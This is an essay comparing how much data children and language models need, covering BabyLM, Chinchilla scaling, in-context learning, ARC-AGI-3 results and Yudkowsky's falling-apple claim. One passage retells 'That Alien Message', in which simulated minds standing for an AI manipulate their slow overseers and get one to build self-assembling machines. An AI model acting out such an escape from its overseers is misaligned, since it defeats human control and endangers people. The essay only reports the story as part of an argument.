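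Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a new category for the 2026 contest, covering English, Dutch and Chinese, in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) follows the 2026 rules and gives scores for models trained on 100 million words of English. The best of them learned how to split words into pieces during training, while most models use a method fixed beforehand.

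| Test | Random guessing | Standard GPT-2 design | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Knowing that things share the properties of their wider category | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Keeping track of which objects are in which box | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

A language model trained on 100 million words learns a good deal of grammar but hardly anything about the world, whereas a child of four can keep track of what is in a box. Frank says that if someone trains GPT-2 on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a ...".

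Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, with no change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and Charpentier and colleagues found that the BabyLM models couldn't do it reliably. Earlier research they cite found that the internal mechanism behind it develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, a person would not reach 2.5 billion words in an 80-year life.

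The contest's second purpose is to learn about children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that we are more likely to learn something about people from experiments on models if models and people have had similar amounts of language.

### Recordings of real infants

Wilkins's article quoting Frank was one of several in August 2026 that compared infants with language models. It is based on interviews in *MIT Technology Review* rather than a new experiment, but researchers have recently run several relevant experiments.

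For *The Richness of Experience*, a 2026 preprint from Princeton, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues recorded 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day through a child's first 1,000 days. For eight of the children, the recordings contained 6 million to 27 million words each. The researchers trained a separate network on each child's recordings, starting from random parameters and taking the days in order. After each day, the network replayed some speech from earlier days, as brains seem to do during sleep. Each network formed sound units that corresponded to English phonemes and then learned thousands of words, at about the same pace as the child.

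This is good evidence that everyday speech contains enough information to pick out words without built-in knowledge of language. It is weaker evidence that the network learned as a child does. The researchers transcribed the original recordings and had a computer read the text aloud to the network, which removed the background noise. They used three settings of the network, such as how much it replayed, to account for the differences in pace between children. They counted a word as learned when the network could reliably predict its sounds, which doesn't require knowing what the word means.

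In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fairly generic network could learn word meanings. They trained it on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking time, yet the network learned to match many everyday words with the right objects.

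A larger test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, had weaker results. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and other institutions developed it from about 1,000 hours of such footage, according to *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Leading methods for learning from pictures and words together did much worse on it than on tidy, edited data. A network with a baby's view of the world can apparently learn to name a ball, but not most of what a two-year-old understands.

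### Sight, sound and touch

The disagreement in June 2026 was about what explains the gap. Patel concluded that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", so making current models bigger won't close the gap. His critics replied that most of it comes from unfair comparisons, because a person starts a new task with years of experience and a brain shaped by evolution, while a network usually starts from random parameters.

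A child also receives much more than words. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. The second eye sees nearly the same scene, so one estimate counts it as a fifth of an eye and concludes that a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Forty trillion tokens at four bits each contain 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. By this estimate, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model.

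Patel's own estimate of everything a person senses by adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits per token, that is at least several hundred times less than the retinal estimate. The two can differ so much because most of what reaches the eye is unchanged from a moment earlier, and it is unclear how much of this repeated input to count. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern's website, calls the raw bit rate meaningless for this reason, and gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a computer screen.

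Patel and Gwern both point to people who are blind or deaf. A person born blind misses the largest part of human sensory input but is no less intelligent. This would be very surprising if the amount of sensory data explained human learning.

The argument is a good objection to counting bits, but it doesn't show that the senses contribute little. A blind child still handles objects, bumps into furniture and talks to people who respond. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That claim is doubtful for a child of signing parents, who may see as much language as other children hear. And deaf children who get little accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with language, so the amount seems to matter.

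Adding pictures to the training data hasn't so far reduced the number of words a model needs by much, which is some evidence that the senses are not the main reason children need fewer words. Gwern notes that training on images as well as text has not greatly changed how quickly models improve with data. In BabyLM's 2024 contest, no entry in the category with pictures beat the organisers' own simple models. Current methods may just be bad at combining pictures with text, in which case children's advantage would come from how they learn as well as from their data.

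### Evolution and the size of the genome

Another possible explanation is that evolution did most of the training before birth. Patel answers that the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, which is about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up about 10 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network.

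But a small prior can save a lot of data. In the earlier calculation for learning from random examples, just 900 bits of background knowledge, or about 110 bytes, saved about nine tenths of the examples. Even the 1 to 2 per cent of the genome that codes for proteins holds around 10 megabytes, and other parts of the genome control when and where those proteins are made.

Patel largely accepts this. He suggests that evolution found good settings for learning, and good measures of success for the brain to learn from, but that the learning itself happens during a lifetime. His critics say something similar when they mention inborn drives such as curiosity. Neither side can say whether such a prior reduces the data a person needs by a factor of ten or of ten thousand.

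Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on prior knowledge in one small case. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and fetches a key to open a door. Then they made versions that hid one kind of familiar cue:

- Plain coloured blocks replaced the ladders, spikes and keys.
- Extra blocks made it hard to see which objects mattered.
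- A textured background hid which surfaces a player could stand on or climb.
- Objects with the same function no longer looked alike.
- The whole game was turned on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways.

Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues all at once, the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved about almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising which moves worked. A reinforcement-learning program that sought out novelty, tested on a smaller version of the game, hardly slowed down when most of these cues were removed, because it had never used them. But it took longer when objects with the same function stopped looking alike.

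A good part of a person's apparent speed at a new game therefore comes from prior knowledge. But people learn some of that knowledge as children, such as what a key is for, and the experiment doesn't separate it from what evolution supplied. It also doesn't show how slow people would be with no prior knowledge. Even in the hardest version, players knew that objects stay where they are and that pressing a button probably does something. That knowledge may speed up learning by far more than the tenfold difference the experiment measured.

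### Learning from one's own attempts

People learn mostly by doing something and seeing what happens, whereas a language model spends most of its training predicting text that people wrote. A child who gets a word wrong hears the right one when it is useful, and can ask about anything confusing. A learner that chooses its observations sometimes needs only a thousandth as many as one that doesn't, as in the example of finding the temperature at which an alloy fails.

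Gwern finds this explanation unconvincing, because children don't choose their data very well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a new game or a computer they seem to act largely at random. Children may choose better than this suggests, since they could notice something different on each viewing, but it's hard to believe that their choices account for a factor of 100,000.

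BabyLM tested the idea directly in 2025, with a category in which a small student model could learn from a larger teacher model. In the organisers' version, the student continued a passage, the teacher corrected its grammar and sense, and the student trained on the corrections. Models in this category generally scored lower than those that only read 100 million words. The students were small and researchers had only just started trying such methods, so this is not strong evidence against practice, but it does show that feedback alone doesn't make a network learn as efficiently as a child.

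### Brain size and the Chinchilla law

Larger networks generally learn more from each token. The brain may have 20 times as many connections as a leading model has parameters, so its size could explain part of the gap in how much data each needs. How much it explains depends on how the benefit of extra parameters shrinks as networks grow.

The usual guide is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) published with the Chinchilla model, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It gives a model's loss as

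*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *α* as 0.34 and *β* as 0.28.

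The computation for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore have 1 per cent more parameters by giving up 1 per cent of the data. This lowers the second term by *α* per cent of its value and raises the third by *β* per cent of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

*α* × *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> = *β* × *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

The parameter term is then *β*/*α* times the data term, and together they come to (1 + *β*/*α*) × *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>.

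With unlimited parameters, the second term disappears. The data term alone can then grow until it equals the old total, which happens when the data shrink by a factor of

(1 + *β*/*α*)<sup>1/*β*</sup> = (1 + 0.28/0.34)<sup>1/0.28</sup> ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large network would therefore still need nearly an eighth as much data as an ordinary compute-optimal model to do equally well. Patel rounds the saving to a factor of ten. A network with 20 times the parameters, enough to bring a 5-trillion-parameter model to the size of a brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5. According to the formula, an infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million tokens would do as well as an ordinary compute-optimal model trained on 1.7 billion, which is less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 was trained on.

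The calculation starts from a model with the best balance between parameters and data. Companies often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with a quarter of the balanced model's parameters and four times its data, the same formula gives a saving of about 47-fold. Part of the smaller model's data makes up for its size.

These numbers describe one way of training, and only over the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Their largest models had about 16 billion parameters, so applying the formula to an infinite network means extrapolating very far. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the results, found that the published formula fitted them poorly, and re-estimated the constants. With their values, about 0.35 and 0.37, the saving is about 7-fold instead of 8.5-fold. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but both assume that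 the parameter term and the data term add up. If very large networks make better use of scarce data in a way the formula omits, neither estimate would account for it.

The formula also doesn't cover changes in the training method, such as those that Kim and colleagues projected could reduce the data needed by up to a factor of five. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more radical change. It speculates that the brain is a hugely oversized network that learns in large steps from a small and varied set of experiences, which makes it bad at memorising and good at generalising. Testing this would require training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps.

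The brain's size is an uncertain explanation for human learning, because nobody knows how many parameters a synapse corresponds to. Gwern also points out that some people lose half their brain in early childhood and still develop surprisingly well, which suggests that a person can learn efficiently with a much smaller network.

### How much of the gap these explanations cover

Even if the 8.5-fold saving from size and the fivefold saving from better training multiplied in full, they would account for a factor of about 44 in a 100,000-fold gap. That would leave a factor of more than 2,000 to come from evolution, the senses, practice, and the fact that models learn many more subjects than a person does.

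On this evidence, Patel is right that extra parameters alone won't make current models learn from words as efficiently as people do. The headline ratio does combine several effects, as his critics say, and the breadth of what models know might be the largest. But the critics have measured few of these effects and haven't shown that together they explain most of the gap. Networks trained on only as many words as a child gets have also learned much less than the child. So there may be a better learning method that nobody has found yet.

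The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the startup Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build systems that learn more like people do. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. That is about the same as the raw ratio of models' training tokens to the words people encounter, and it has the same weakness. The company is considering new measures of success for training, and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the method by which nearly all neural networks adjust their parameters.

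Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, has founded Core Automation and was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. He wants models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience. The best data saving in the q0 experiments was about thirteenfold. The Decoder describes funding and plans at both companies, but no measured savings yet.

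## How little data a trained model needs for a new task

The comparisons between models and children are about the total data each needs, but a trained model can need very little more to learn a new task. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that GPT-3 could pick up many language tasks from ten to a hundred examples in its input. Its broad training had given it a prior that already contained many patterns, so the examples only had to indicate which one applied.

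### Picking up a task from the input

Suppose the input is "Oslo Norway, Lima Peru, Cairo" and a language model has to continue it. Roughly, in-context learning works like this:

1. The network turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. At each position, it compares that list with the lists at earlier positions and copies information from those that match. Researchers call this operation attention.
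3. Some of these comparisons find earlier places that resemble the current one and fetch what came next. After "Oslo" and "Lima" came a country.
4. Later layers combine "a country goes here" with what the parameters store about Cairo, and "Egypt" gets a high probability.

The model's parameters do not change, so it keeps nothing of the task once the input is gone. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) identifies parts of the network that carry out the third step.

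One can read this process as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs the possible tasks by how well each explains the examples:

*P*(next | examples) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*(next | *t*, examples) × *P*(*t* | examples)

The sum runs over the tasks *t* that the model can represent. Suppose that "capital, then country" starts with a weight of one in a million, and each example is 100 times more likely under that pattern than under the alternatives. Three examples bring the odds to even, and five bring them to 10,000 to 1 in its favor. With a starting weight of 10<sup>−30</sup>, it would take 15 examples to reach even odds, and with a starting weight of zero, no number of examples would be enough.

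*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) proposed this reading and proved that it holds for a simplified kind of text. It is less clear whether real models learn anything from the examples beyond which task to do. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, barely fell. The examples had apparently just shown the models what kind of question to expect. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label, and the largest models followed the reversed labels, so they were using the information in them.

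The best experiment I know of on this question used arithmetic instead of language, so the researchers controlled exactly what the network had already been trained on.

Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-context Learning for Regression*, trained transformers to continue lists of inputs and outputs, where each list followed a linear rule. When trained on few rules, the network treated every new list as if it followed one of them, and failed on lists that followed a different rule. When trained on tens of thousands of rules, it fitted new rules about as well as a standard statistical method does. So the same procedure can produce a network that handles only the tasks it was trained on or one that can learn new tasks, depending on how varied the training was.

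### A slow loop that produces a fast one

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, has two loops. The outer loop adjusts a network's parameters over many tasks, and in the inner loop the adjusted network learns a single task.

Suppose a developer draws a coin's bias at random, has a network predict 1,000 flips one by one, and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The developer repeats this for a million coins, so the outer loop uses a billion flips. No forecaster can beat Laplace's rule on average over such coins, so training pushes the network towards it. The developer then freezes the parameters. In the inner loop, the network can now learn about a new coin from only four flips. If all four are heads, it should put the probability of another at about five sixths.

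The outer loop also limits what the inner loop can learn. If every training coin had landed heads between 70 and 76 per cent of the time, the network would have learned to keep its forecasts in that range, and it would do badly on a coin that rarely lands heads.

TabPFN applies the same idea to tables of data, such as hospital records with one row per patient. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) generated about 130 million artificial tables. For each one, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, ran random numbers through it, and recorded some of the results as columns. TabPFN learned to fill in missing entries in one column from the complete rows. Given a real table, it reads the complete rows as input and predicts the missing entries in a single pass, with no further training.

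On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the best earlier methods tuned for four hours. Successors such as TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL handle much larger tables.

TabPFN is strong evidence of real learning from small data, because all 130 million tables it was trained on were synthetic. Its predictions about a disease must therefore come from the patients' rows and a general expectation about how causes produce data. But it still needs data from real patients, and the saving was modest. According to the University of Freiburg, where much of the work took place, TabPFN needs half as much data as the best earlier model to reach the same accuracy.

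### A thousand examples, or one

In 2025 several groups found that a language model could become much better at mathematics from very little extra training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from a set of 59,000, and used a Google model to produce a worked solution to each. They trained Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions for 26 minutes, which raised its score on the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition from 8 to 15. Forcing the trained model to think for longer raised its score to 17. Training on all 59,000 questions gave a score of 16, and training on 1,000 picked at random gave 11.

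In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues got a similar result with 817 examples. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics and that it learned from the examples how to use that knowledge. One of their tests supports this. After training on the same examples, an older Qwen model of the same size, which had weaker earlier training in mathematics, solved only about a tenth of the competition problems, compared with 57 per cent for the newer model.

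Wang, Yang and colleagues went further in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a small Qwen mathematics model repeatedly on one problem, which was to calculate how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail. The model's score on 500 other problems rose from 36 to 73.6 per cent, even though the answer used for the reward was slightly wrong, at 12.8 miles an hour instead of 12.7.

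The model trained on only one example, but it attempted that problem about a million times, since each training step involved about 1,000 attempts and scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. Most of the improvement came from formatting. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format raised the score to 65 per cent, so the sail problem accounts for the last 8.6 points. Being told whether its answers to the sail problem were right, even a million times, can't teach the model the geometry or number theory in the other 500 problems, so it must have had that knowledge already.

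*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives still stronger evidence that such training brings out skill a model already has. Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, raised a Qwen model's score on the same 500 problems by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. They did little for models from other families, which suggests that they amplified a habit particular to Qwen, such as working through problems in computer code.

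Reinforcement learning can apparently add new skills too. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems, and reports that it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed to solve in any number of attempts. The contrast fits the Bayesian picture, in which a few examples are enough to select a pattern that already has some weight, but far more are needed to build up a pattern that has almost no weight.

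### An unfamiliar game with no instructions

These experiments all tested subjects that the models' earlier training had covered in some form. A better test of the claim about AI risk is whether a system can master an entirely unfamiliar environment. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after 44 million practice games is skilled but not necessarily very intelligent.

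*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes small games that test this. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers relied only on basic knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, bounce and fall, and left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures like keys. They ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to check that luck alone wouldn't complete any level after the first.

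A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it used compared with people:

(human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes ten therefore scores 1 per cent, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. At launch the human figure was the second-best result among ten first-time players, but the Foundation later switched to the median of players who finished the level.

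| System | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch (as rescored) | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's own context management | September | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare across companies.

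The gap between Astra's two scores reflects memory more than learning, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work the game out again. The same thing had happened to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness and 38.3 per cent with two general settings switched on. These two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the second is almost five times the first, whereas the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a threefold increase. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

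With its provider's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

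These games give a learner a lot of information per action. One screen can hold up to 16,384 bits (4,096 cells at four bits each), while a pass/fail reward gives at most one bit, though most of each screen repeats the previous one. The rules are also fixed and involve no chance, so a single observation can settle a question about them, whereas a drug trial would need thousands of patients to settle its question.

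### Whether practice on similar games explains the rise

The score counts only the system's actions in the new game. Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account, but outsiders don't know how many similar games a company used in training.

There is good reason to suspect that they used some. For the two earlier versions of the test, which were static puzzles, *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, the model would have seen so many similar ones that it would hardly need to adapt to a supposedly new one. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or design. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the test's private numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned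 it. This shows that the model had been exposed to the puzzles, but not how much of its score came from that exposure.

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the new games' format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's results on those games with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by much less. In one game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the bad result could be a one-off, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC games despite doing much worse overall.

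Both could be right. Practice on thousands of related games is an outer loop, and it can produce a player that really does learn the next game quickly. How far this ability extends beyond the training games is an open question. A program with a prior that suits only this kind of puzzle can solve some of the puzzles without any training data. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) that a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules using hand-written hints about objects and shapes, scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

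Strategies that people write for one game can fail completely on another. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which it had a hand-made harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's result is more impressive because neither of its harnesses contained strategies for particular games. It is good evidence of fast learning within this family of games, but much weaker evidence of how fast Astra would learn in laboratories or markets, where the rules are open-ended and partly random.

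### Hundreds of experts for one skill

Companies still buy a lot of teaching material, which suggests that trained models don't learn every new task this easily. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel points to job advertisements from firms that supply AI developers with training data. The firms want people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to draft market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. He argues that a lack of basic education can't explain why the models need so much data, since a trained programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another language.

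This is the best argument against reading too much into few-example results, because it concerns marginal data. But companies may find it worth buying far more data than a model needs to become competent. A firm that sells a product to millions of users will pay for the last few percentage points of reliability, and for unusual cases that one human employee might never meet. Patel himself notes that a company can spread the cost of such training over billions of sessions.

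He also takes Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months as evidence that data drives progress. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, he says, but they can't copy training tricks that way. The inference is plausible but indirect, since published research and staff who change jobs also spread ideas quickly.

Robots provide a cleaner comparison because their developers have reported how much data particular tasks took. In *π0*, Black and colleagues (2024) at the company Physical Intelligence first trained a general robot model on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Teaching it another task then took about five hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. The earlier training clearly helped, but a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. The extra data needed for a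 new task seems to shrink most when earlier training covers nearly everything the task involves, as it does for school mathematics but not yet for laundry.

### Telling fast learning from wide coverage

A system can do well on a new task because it learns fast or because its training already covered something very similar. We can tell these apart by tracking its performance as it sees more data, but not from a single score. A system that relies on similar training should do well from the start and gain little from further observations. Opus 5, for example, stated a game's rules before its first move. A fast learner may know little about the task at first, but its predictions should improve quickly as it sees more evidence.

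Testers can also change a task in ways that past training wouldn't have prepared a system for. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes controlled variations of ARC tasks to test whether a solver transfers an abstract idea, and whether it revises its beliefs when an interactive game contradicts them. For example, a tester could reverse one of a game's rules halfway through without changing how the game looks. A system that had mostly memorised the genre would tend to keep following the usual rule, while a good learner would notice the change within a few moves.

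Only a developer can run the most direct experiment. The developer would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would get no grid games or similar puzzles, and then test both on the same unfamiliar games. If the copy without that practice needed about as few actions as the other, practice on similar games couldn't explain the result. If its scores fell back towards those of March 2026, most of the apparent speed would have come from training data that the action count leaves out.

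## Could a superintelligence work out physics from a few video frames?

GPT-6 Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text before it played its first ARC-AGI-3 game. But the best-known claim about learning from little data is about an imaginary system that may have seen almost nothing. It comes from *That Alien Message*, mostly a short story, which Yudkowsky published in May 2008.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, one star a second, each by a factor of exactly 256. If brighter stands for one and dimmer for zero, the bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, like the rows of a picture. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

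The world's scientists then spend ten years on this one grid and are left with two theories, either that it is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton. To catch theories that merely fit the known data, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

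The people in the story turn out to stand for an AI. They live in a simulation, and the aliens who run it think vastly more slowly than they do. They work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and get an unsuspecting alien to mix the ingredients for self-assembling machines. This takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the people inside.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information that reached his senses. He accepts that finite data can support only so many conclusions, but he thinks people wrongly assume that humans are already close to this limit. His own standard for how much can be learned from data is Solomonoff's learner.

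Yudkowsky then makes his often-quoted claim that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if that showed a bent blade of grass. He calls the theory "a hypothesis under direct consideration", not necessarily one the superintelligence would believe, and allows that Newton's mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis. He doesn't say what the superintelligence knew beforehand, and the claim would be trivial if it had read a physics textbook.

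*[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reposts a summary from the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place. The summary makes a weaker claim, that a large team of physicists could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Even that is slightly too strong if the team has only the apple's positions. The team would need three positions to detect an acceleration and a fourth to check that it is constant.

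### How much evidence it takes to find a hypothesis

Yudkowsky had made a related argument the year before, in *Einstein's Arrogance*. In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test general relativity during a solar eclipse. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the results disagreed with his theory, and Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

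Yudkowsky thinks Einstein's confidence in his equations was less arrogant than it sounds. Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. To think of the right equations, Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick them out from the alternatives. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough, so he probably had far more.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and most of them are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Suppose the evidence leaves 1,000 theories equally plausible, and 1,000 physicists each believe in a different one. One of them will be right, and will look as if he had ten more bits of evidence than he did.

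Einstein had good evidence, though little of it came from casually watching things fall. Loránd Eötvös had shown, to better than one part in ten million, that gravity accelerates different materials equally. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). These results take very few bits to write down, but they were valuable because they concerned the points on which theories of gravity differ.

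### A physicist's objections

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is the most detailed reply to the apple claim. In it, titotal interprets the claim as being about what the superintelligence would believe. After three frames, it would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of theories, and after one frame of an apple and one of grass, it would give relativity a decent probability. This is a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. While titotal acknowledges other readings, the essay points out that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that a theory is useful only if there is reason to believe it.

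titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle move further than points near its edge, while some markings disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that things can speed up. After that the returns fall quickly, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

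None of this reveals that masses attract each other. Two falling apples speed up at the same rate in the same direction, not towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but so weakly that each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about 7 billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, he needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance in a draught-proof enclosure.

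Several explanations simpler than Newton's fit the video just as well. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything equally, or objects naturally accelerate downwards, or the camera is on a spaceship speeding up. Newton's requires an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. One commenter thought this less far-fetched than it sounds, because anyone looking at a picture assumes that the world continues beyond its edge.

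The spaceship is more interesting than titotal allows. General relativity starts from the idea that nobody inside a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration, so a learner that thought the room might be an accelerating spaceship would have found one of Einstein's clues. For the same reason, video from a small room can't show whether things fall because of gravity or because the room is accelerating.

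titotal also reveals that both pictures in the essay, the apple and the grass, were computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence couldn't be sure that its own pictures were any different, and someone simulating a single apple would have no reason to program relativity. Commenters replied that the artists had modelled their apple on real ones, so even a fake contains clues about the world it came from. That is true, but those clues are much fainter than the ones in a real photograph.

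### The arithmetic of the apple

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, and *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>3</sub> are the distances the apple has fallen in three successive frames. With *g* as the acceleration due to gravity,

*y*<sub>3</sub> − 2*y*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub> = *g* × (1/30)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 11 mm

If each pixel covers 1 mm, this is 11 pixels, so the acceleration is easy to see.

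At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction by a fraction of the order of

*GM* / (*Rc*<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

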